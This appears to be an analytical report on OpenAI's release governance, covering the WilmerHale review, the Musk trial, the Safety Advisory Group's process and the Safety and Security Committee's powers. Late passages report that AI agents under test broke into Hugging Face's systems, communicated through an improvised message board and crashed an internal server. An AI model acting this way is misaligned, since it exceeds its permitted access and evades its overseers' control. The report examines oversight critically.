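In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

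WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever's deposition supports this criticism. He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had followed up.

OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review contains no finding on whether Altman told the directors the truth about ChatGPT, the GPT-4 features or GPT-4 Turbo, although many people read the review as clearing him of the complaints about safety reviews. A director can lose trust in a chief executive because of wrong information about a safety process without believing that any product is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which had called Altman "not consistently candid",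 accurately described the directors' reasons, but this doesn't mean that WilmerHale agreed with them.

The full report might contain one, but OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The investigators' client was also a board whose formation Altman had made a condition of his return. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

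The new board set up a hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns anonymously, which could help with the problem Toner described.

### The case for Altman and OpenAI

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the Board", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" and blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. When Musk's lawyer listed the former colleagues who had accused Altman of dishonesty, Altman disagreed with them.

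Each episode could have an innocent explanation. Altman may have forgotten to mention a small test or misunderstood a lawyer, and perhaps nobody had told him that the directors wanted to hear about research previews. Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". Their experience deserves some weight, although Altman had just lost his job over this complaint and had good reason to be careful with the next board.

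Other witnesses defended OpenAI's attitude to safety. Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on it. He joined the board in August 2024, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what the earlier directors had been told. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who had worked there since 2017 and held a stake worth more than $50 million, called the company deeply committed to safety. Both may well be right about the staff's work, but the former directors' complaint was about what the board was told.

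### What the court decided

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

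According to Local News Matters, the claims were breach of a charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding the breach. The jury was not asked to decide whether OpenAI reviewed its models properly. Musk used the safety evidence to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and the jurors did not have to decide whether it had.

Schizer's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo remains untested for the same reason. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle is sensible, because a board that excuses skipped reviews whenever nothing goes wrong will soon have no reviews, but the court never found that Altman had done what Schizer was asked to assume.

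The old board had about as much authority over releases as anyone could have, since it could fire the person in charge of them, but it couldn't use that authority over a launch it hadn't heard about. The directors bear some of the blame, because after ChatGPT they could have required written notice of every release or told the DSB to report to them directly. No witness seems to have described either rule. Even with such rules, the directors would have depended on what management chose to tell them, because managers would have written the notices and prepared the files.

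## Who inside OpenAI decides on a release?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a new model, or picks someone else to decide. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first examines the safety evidence and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive may reject. This arrangement dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Version 2 replaced the beta in April 2025 and was apparently still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

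### One model's route to release

The example below applies the steps in version 2 to a hypothetical OpenAI model that is much better at biology than its predecessors.

Staff begin with automated tests, some of which check whether the model could help someone with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. They test a version that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its safety training. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better ways to draw it out.

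Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff choose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level, either High or Critical. A model has High capability in biology if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It has Critical capability if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The policy requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

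Suppose the imaginary model scores above the indicative threshold on several tests. Staff put the scores in the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, such as signs that the model saw the questions during training. The SAG can then find that the model has High capability or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI describes a third option, finding that a model hasn't crossed the High threshold, only for models whose scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. A model that scored above them would presumably need a deep dive before the SAG could reach that finding.

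If the SAG settles on High, staff write the Safeguards Report. For misuse, they can argue that users can't get the dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does much damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as how quickly human reviewers respond to alerts in the case of monitoring. OpenAI also considers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm without any malicious user.

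After reading the report, the SAG might find that the model's filter misses dangerous questions in less common languages. It could ask for more tests of the filter, or propose that only vetted biologists get full answers until staff fix it. OpenAI doesn't list outright refusal among the SAG's options. If no existing safeguard were good enough, the SAG would have to ask for one that didn't exist yet, which would amount to a refusal.

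The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the policy defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The policy doesn't allow the chief executive to release a High model with insufficient safeguards. But if the chief executive and the SAG disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, the chief executive's view prevails unless the board steps in.

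### Who sits on the SAG?

Appendix B of the policy sets out who decides what, but it has no list of members, no minimum size and no rule about conflicts of interest. Version 2 of the policy calls the members "leaders" from across the company, while OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement released with it, calls them "internal safety leaders". The difference matters because a head of product has a stronger interest in a launch than a head of safety does.

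There is no voting rule either. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation could reflect the chair's view even if most members opposed it. Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms and may be reappointed, and leadership expects the chair's role to rotate. OpenAI says this balances experience with fresh perspectives, but it also lets leadership drop an awkward member at the end of the year without firing anyone.

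The chief executive therefore chooses the advisers and their chair, and can delegate the final decision to any colleague. Appendix B doesn't rule out delegating it to the executive in charge of the product.

This arrangement is defensible, because someone has to be answerable for a release, and responsibility becomes unclear when a committee can block a decision without bearing the commercial consequences. OpenAI's stated worry about a "filibuster" is also reasonable, since an advisory group with no deadline could block a release by never finishing its review. But OpenAI's clause is much broader than necessary. It lets leadership decide without the SAG's participation at all, when a deadline for the SAG's advice would have prevented stalling.

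The SAG does have the final word on a few things. It approves the threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides unclear cases about which models the policy covers. These decisions come early in the process and affect what staff test for and which models get a review. The group also reviews proposed changes to the policy, but there too it can only recommend.

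Appendix B also has a fast track for emergencies, not for faster launches. If OpenAI suddenly learns that a model is more dangerous than it thought, staff can ask the SAG to handle the report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership.

### What changed after the beta

The beta also gave leadership the final decision and included the "filibuster" clause. Version 2 changed much of the process around that decision.

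| Matter | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, plus the documents on each case without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", plus any reports the board requires |
| Condition for release | A risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
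| Outside checks on tests | Audits by independent third parties | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | No commitment |
| Information for employees | Reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions | A summary on request |

The most important change is probably in what the board receives. The old directors had complained that they learned about launches late or by accident, and the beta's promise of documents "without needing to proactively ask" would have largely fixed that. Version 2 omits the promise. By then, OpenAI had made leadership responsible for briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on major releases, so directors may still get much of the same information. But management chooses what goes into a briefing, whereas under the beta the directors would have received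 the papers themselves.

The new condition for release is harder to judge. Under the beta, staff would add safeguards to a model, run the same tests again and release it only if the score had fallen far enough. OpenAI later called this approach "flawed", and it was probably right. A model that refuses every test question looks harmless, even if a simple jailbreak would restore the dangerous ability. It makes more sense to examine each safeguard separately, as staff do for the Safeguards Report. But the old rule gave outsiders a fairly clear limit. Anyone could have objected to the release of a model with a "high" score, whereas it's much harder to show that a risk wasn't "sufficiently" small.

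OpenAI said it ended the drills because it was moving to continuous testing of its safeguards. Continuous testing is a good way to find weaknesses in a filter, but in 2023 OpenAI wanted the drills partly to test how the organisation would respond to pressure from its own business and culture.

The beta also included two worked examples, one about a persuasive model and one about a model with dangerous hacking skills. In both, the SAG accepts the evidence, leadership agrees with the SAG and the board doesn't overrule anyone. Neither version includes an example in which the chief executive rejects the SAG's advice or requires anyone to tell the board when this happens, although under the beta the directors would have had the case file.

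Version 2 also no longer names the team that writes the reports, a job the beta gave to the Preparedness team. That makes it hard to know how much it matters whether OpenAI disbanded that team in July 2026, which is disputed, as Constantin covered. OpenAI could follow version 2 without a separate team, but how well informed the SAG is would still depend on the people who prepare its reports.

### How strict can the review be?

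Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public, as well as major changes to how an existing model is used. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of such a change, so a feature like the GPT-4 fine-tuning that Toner asked about would now probably need a separate review. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies. This is better than the situation in 2023, when Altman and Murati disagreed over what a lawyer had said about GPT-4 Turbo.

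But the SAG can settle doubts about whether the policy covers an update only if someone raises them, and a product team that feels sure its update is minor may never ask. A small update falls under the policy if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable, but somebody has to test it to find that out. OpenAI doesn't promise to record or publish the cases it considers exempt.

The SAG also has a lot of freedom in how it interprets the evidence. OpenAI wants it to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This makes sense because test scores only roughly indicate what a criminal could do with a model. A group that followed the scores mechanically would overestimate the risk when a test was too easy and underestimate it when testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

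The objection is that people under pressure to launch will find reasons to discount bad results. With enough separate pieces of evidence, at least one will nearly always support release. OpenAI does claim to have used its discretion cautiously, writing in its Frontier Governance Framework that it had treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That counts in the company's favour, but it's easier to label a model High than to hold back its launch, since OpenAI can still release a High model once it considers the safeguards sufficient.

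OpenAI also instructs the SAG to keep its recommendations narrow and avoid disruption where possible, while still mitigating the risk of severe harm. Colleagues will soon stop listening to reviewers who demand a month of extra tests for every small doubt, and they are more likely to act on a precise request. But the chief executive already has every reason to consider the disruption a delay would cause. If the SAG softens its advice to avoid disruption and the chief executive then weighs the same disruption against that advice, the company has counted it twice. This would be less of a problem if the SAG gave its full view of the danger and left commercial considerations to leadership.

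OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework called a pause "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". Version 2 dropped this phrase, which discouraged the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) from recommending pauses but was also the only explicit statement that it might have to.

The clause on competitors is the most controversial. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. The argument for this is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter at OpenAI protects hardly anyone and makes the product worse for honest biologists.

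OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its own rules in response to another developer's release. It must rigorously confirm that the release has changed the situation, and judge that relaxing the rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

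These conditions could allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose, hypothetically, that its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model that stops 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still be the more protective company. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since attackers would use the competitor's model anyway. A third developer could then make the same argument, citing both weaker models. Even if each company's claim were true, the public would end up with several badly protected models and no strict developer. The duty to announce the change is probably the best protection, because it would give critics and regulators a chance to respond.

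The SAG also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's duty to make a public announcement doesn't apply to this ordinary judgement. It is unclear where considering the baseline ends and relaxing the requirements begins, so a competitor's release might make the SAG more lenient without anyone outside OpenAI hearing about it.

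### Which records has the public seen?

OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This is a useful check because employees could compare what the SAG recommended with what the company then did. They could also report any violation they saw, and OpenAI has committed to investigating such reports.

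OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model over the High threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may shorten or redact this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. The policy limits the promise to "major deployments", but in its announcement OpenAI spoke of publishing findings with every frontier model release.

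The public has mostly seen system cards and blog posts, which can contain a good deal of test data but present conclusions as the company's own. In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Both findings begin with a version of "we believe", and the post doesn't mention the SAG, so readers can't tell whether the group agreed or whether it asked for something that leadership turned down.

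No complete Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report or written SAG recommendation appears to be public. OpenAI has fair reasons to keep parts of them private, since a list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. It would take much less risk by publishing one line with each release that states what the SAG recommended and whether leadership followed it.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

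SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, which gives the paperwork more legal weight. The framework also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

Its main addition to the approval process is a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including what could make that justification fail. OpenAI writes it using the SAG's recommendations and, where available, input from outside experts. For the imaginary biology model, the justification might be that a filter catches nearly all questions about weapons, which would no longer be true if somebody published a reliable jailbreak.

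A justification that states its conditions is better than a bare approval, because people can later check whether the conditions came true. In the EU, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting a risk has materially weakened, it must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the justification, and it doesn't name the person who approves it. It refers to Appendix B for that, and it's unclear whether this reference makes Appendix B legally binding too.

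The SAG has a smaller role in changing this document than in changing the older one. It is one of several parties that may propose an update, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI must publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

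### The planned rewrite

OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A review just before release could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

The rewrite was also late by OpenAI's own standard. In version 2, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On September 1, two weeks after describing the new framework as future work, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

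Some of the new rules took effect before the rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitoring of training and testing. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. These staff can therefore stop a training run themselves, while the SAG still has to ask leadership to hold back a release.

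## What has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee done?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even after the chief executive has decided to go ahead. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and had held up other releases by asking for more information. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

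### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI announced the committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after it began training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024). Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, had just left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

The first version of the committee had little independence. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five OpenAI employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's projects, and several employees were reviewing their own teams' work. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

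This membership made some sense for the committee's first task, examining OpenAI's safety processes and suggesting improvements within 90 days, because the people who run a process usually know its gaps. It made much less sense for checking whether a particular model was ready for release.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Kolter joined in August. On September 16, 2024, OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review and turned the SSC into an oversight committee of the board, with authority to delay a release. Kolter became chair, and Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members. Morris interpreted Altman's departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

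The review produced recommendations in five areas, and OpenAI said it was adopting them. Much of the published text is vague. For example, OpenAI promised to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work. The most concrete results were the change to the committee and a plan for a single safety framework with clear criteria for launches, which the SSC would approve. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models, including what the company learned from monitoring them after release.

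In the same announcement, OpenAI said the committee had reviewed its o1 model. OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first public version, and the board had given the committee its new authority only the day before the announcement. The committee therefore very probably reviewed o1 while it could only advise and Altman was still a member, so the review doesn't show how the independent committee uses its power.

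### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure to raise money more easily, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had standing to object, because California's supervises charitable assets in the state and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

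Under the new structure, the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the company, then worth some $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation's stake gains value when the company does well, so even the nonprofit's directors have a financial reason to favour a launch.

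Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule applies to the company's board as well as to the Safety and Security Committee. It is strict but hard to enforce, because a director who is worried about a competitor can nearly always put the worry in terms of the mission, for example by arguing that OpenAI has to stay ahead in order to make AI safe.

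The SSC stays with the Foundation instead of moving to the company. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model's risks are below the thresholds in OpenAI's own policies, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also states. For example, the SSC could stop a model because it was bad for its users' mental health, even if the model passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm.

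The Californian memorandum also requires a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In 2024 OpenAI did not specify who decides when a safety concern is resolved. The approval right gives that decision to the committee, which can therefore veto the company's managers. The Foundation's board could probably still weaken the committee, since the board created the committee's powers by resolution, but it has to notify the Californian attorney general before any material change.

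Neither the contract nor the resolution appears to be public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers from two advocacy groups that had pressed for stronger nonprofit control, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". A decision to release a model that could help hackers surely counts, but a decision to resume testing after an accident might not, depending on the wording.

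The chair of the SSC can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and the board's committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. These rights are useful only if managers keep the directors informed. In 2022, the independent directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, so access to the directors' papers wouldn't have helped much. The unpublished contract may contain stronger rights to information.

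California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement alone. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum has no similar requirement for members of the SSC, so the office may hear about the SSC's work mostly from other people.

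Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. This suggests that the attorneys general mainly made that authority permanent. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have taken the SSC's powers away as easily as it had granted them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but maintained that the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

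Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That fairly described the public evidence at the time, but Kolter's later testimony about delays is evidence against it.

### Who sits on the committee?

OpenAI appears to have last published a full list of the committee's members in September 2024, when there were four. The Associated Press still counted four in November 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would join. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members.

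| Member | Background | On the company's board? | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | No, but may attend | In 2024, adviser to the AI security startup Gray Swan and "Chief Expert" at Bosch |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of US Cyber Command | Yes | No commercial tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
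| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | No commercial tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, non-voting observer | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021; advises a US government AI centre |

Three of the SSC's five members are also directors of the company they oversee. They must ignore profit on the SSC but may consider it on the company's board, except in decisions about safety or security. The California memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it. One practical benefit of the overlap is that members who sit on the company's board will hear about its plans early.

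Commercial ties are less of a problem on the committee than on the Foundation's board as a whole. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors in early September 2026 as having business ties to OpenAI or its market, and D'Angelo was the only one of them on the SSC. He voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so his company's dependence on OpenAI hasn't always made him deferential. Kolter's work for Gray Swan, which OpenAI (2024) disclosed when he joined the board, is also relevant because AI developers are natural customers for such a firm.

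Christiano is probably the most critical person OpenAI has put on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the issues.

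An expert with these views will probably ask harder questions about a model's safety tests than a lawyer or a retired general would. But he has one vote of perhaps five, and the committee's voting rules aren't public. He is also keeping his job at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI.

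The appointment also bears on OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general to add, within a year, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only one. Christiano satisfies the Delaware wording, which requires two such directors. The California memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. Read strictly, this meant that someone already on the board in October 2025 would give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, so nine directors still sat on both boards when Christiano joined.

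### Does the committee have any staff?

The members are part-time, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a budget for the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive by September.

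Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may read too much into the remark, since the lawyer had asked about staff for safety research, and the Foundation isn't supposed to do the company's research. Still, the committee needs people who can read that research closely in order to question it.

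The SSC may not need many employees of its own. Under the Californian memorandum, the company must give the Foundation whatever staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, for free. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with its safety and security teams. But borrowed staff would be checking the work of colleagues they'd later return to. Even two or three independent analysts would make a large difference to a committee of five part-time members.

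The committee also depends on employees being willing to tell it about problems. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. They denied leaking to the press and said they believed they had stayed within their jobs. The letter gives only their side, but fear among employees would make it harder for the SSC to learn about problems such as failed tests, whether or not the firings were justified.

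### The committee's known acts

Only five acts of the SSC appear to be public:

1. Between May and September 2024 it carried out the 90-day review and made recommendations to the board. OpenAI announced this.
2. By mid-September 2024 it had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1. OpenAI announced this too.
3. It formally requested the delay of a release on two occasions before May 12, 2026. Kolter said so under oath, and Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript.
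4. "Many other times", in Kolter's words, it asked for information or data before its final review, and this delayed the model. The source is the same testimony.
5. In July 2026 it took on oversight of OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI announced the arrangement, according to Not For Private Gain, but what the committee then did isn't public.

The two delays are the best evidence that the SSC does more than approve what managers bring it. Kolter had reason to portray the committee as active, and his testimony helped OpenAI's defence against Musk. But giving a false number under oath would have been risky, since OpenAI's records could contradict it. Not For Private Gain, which has criticised OpenAI on many other points, accepted the testimony and rated the company compliant on this commitment.

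Kolter didn't say how many releases the committee had reviewed or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell how much the delays mean. Two requests would be a lot out of ten reviews but few out of a hundred, and a delay could have lasted a day while staff finished a report or two months while they rebuilt a safeguard. Kolter said that the committee "sort of formally requested a delay", which leaves it unclear whether the members voted. He also said there was no pushback, perhaps because managers respect the committee or perhaps because the requests caused them little inconvenience. Nobody has described an occasion when the company wanted to go ahead and the SSC forced it to stop.

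The requests for data are also encouraging, because they suggest that members read the files before the final review and noticed when something was missing.

It is unclear what the committee knew before the fifth act. In May 2026, some OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents under test were communicating through an improvised message board, but didn't understand its significance. On June 27, other staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about any of this. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could have asked for stronger safeguards, but only if somebody had alerted it within days.

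### Should the committee's decisions stay secret?

In November 2025, six months before he testified, Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He said its remit included cyberattacks, biological weapons, the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and harm to users' mental health. But he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

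There is a reasonable case for confidentiality. Employees may be more open about a model's faults if they don't expect their words to be published. From news of a delay, attackers could learn that a model has a weakness, and competitors could learn the launch schedule. Managers might also resist a delay much harder if it were certain to be widely reported, especially as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public.

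The objection is that outsiders can't assess a power they never see anyone use. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just the words on paper", and that nobody outside yet knew which. If a committee won't say whether it has intervened, outsiders can't tell whether it intervenes often or never.

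Kolter's testimony weakens the case for complete secrecy. He told a court the number of formal delays, and disclosing this doesn't seem to have exposed a weakness in any model or discouraged anyone from talking to the committee. The good reasons for confidentiality apply mostly to the details of recent cases. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of delays, with their length and a general reason for each, and leave out the models' names if necessary.

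Not For Private Gain has asked for roughly this in the annual public report that the Californian memorandum requires from OpenAI. It has also asked the company to publish both the board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the relevant wording of the contract. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could easily start with these two documents, because they set out general powers and probably don't describe any particular model's weaknesses.

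## How closely were OpenAI's releases of 2024 to mid-2026 reviewed?

OpenAI rushed the review of GPT-4o in May 2024, as a member of its preparedness team more or less admitted. The reviews it has described since late 2025 look more careful, and the company now publishes some of the conclusions of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). But it released GPT-5.3-Codex after testers had found ways around its safeguards, and GPT-5.5 before a government tester could check the final fixes.

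### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the beta Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months earlier. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the new tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and staff fitted the tests into one week despite complaints. The report relied on three anonymous sources, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

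OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously in the company's defence, said that he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, so there would have been a launch to celebrate either way.

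The fallback was sensible because it let reviewers reject the final model without cancelling the launch, which the leaders would surely have resisted much harder. But it did not protect against a danger that both versions shared and the earlier tests had missed.

The same employee said the team had held practice runs for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought the week was long enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

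The SAG probably had even less time. The team warned the group beforehand that it would have limited time to analyse the results, which it received as a scorecard of risks. Nobody seems to have said how many days it had or whether it asked for changes. The leaders who had set the launch date also appointed the group's members.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful for the company's teams, but that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, but she didn't say who had asked for this.

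The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough to test GPT-4o. Many employees expected the model to pass, so the rush may have done little harm. But a tight schedule leaves hardly any time to investigate surprising results, which are the main reason to test.

The Post also quoted two named former employees, but neither described the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, criticised OpenAI's priorities in general. William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he was describing earlier products. The preparedness employee is a better witness on GPT-4o, and his admissions are believable because he was defending the process.

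Some of this no longer applies, because version 2 of the framework removed the scorecard. Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Did testing get even shorter in 2025?

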